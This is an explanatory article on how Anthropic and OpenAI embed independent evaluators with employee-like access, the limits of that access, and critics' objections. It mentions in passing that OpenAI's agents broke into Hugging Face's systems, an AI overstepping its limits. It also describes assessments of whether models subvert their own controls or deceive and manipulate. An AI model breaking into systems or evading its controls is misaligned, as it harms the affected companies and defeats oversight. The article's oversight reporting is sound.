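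Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only a model's final version misses risks that arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's.

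Anthropic has begun to do this. The first evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has objected, in an open letter, to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish its results. Employees who study the model's internals can presumably read and steer activations, so METR's access could include both, but readers of its results should check what the team could actually do.

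OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls (six people, four months) |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour (six weeks) |
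| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, for debugging and alignment |

Even six weeks is 30 business days, which is generous by earlier standards. The access is narrower than an employee's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what Apollo will get, including relevant code and datasets, results of training runs and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. Activations and steering, which Apollo had asked for in May, aren't on the list. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Of the four firms, Goodfire seems the most likely to work with activations, because its business is studying models' internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though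 Goodfire will also publish its findings.

Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of the September pledge. On the reported terms, at least this first phase does fall short.

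Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

The agreement does allow Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. OpenAI can restrict the evidence Apollo publishes, so readers will need those explanations to judge how far to trust a favourable conclusion. None of the four assignments, as described, checks whether the model customers talk to has been steered, so an operator that builds on OpenAI's models would still have to arrange that check itself.
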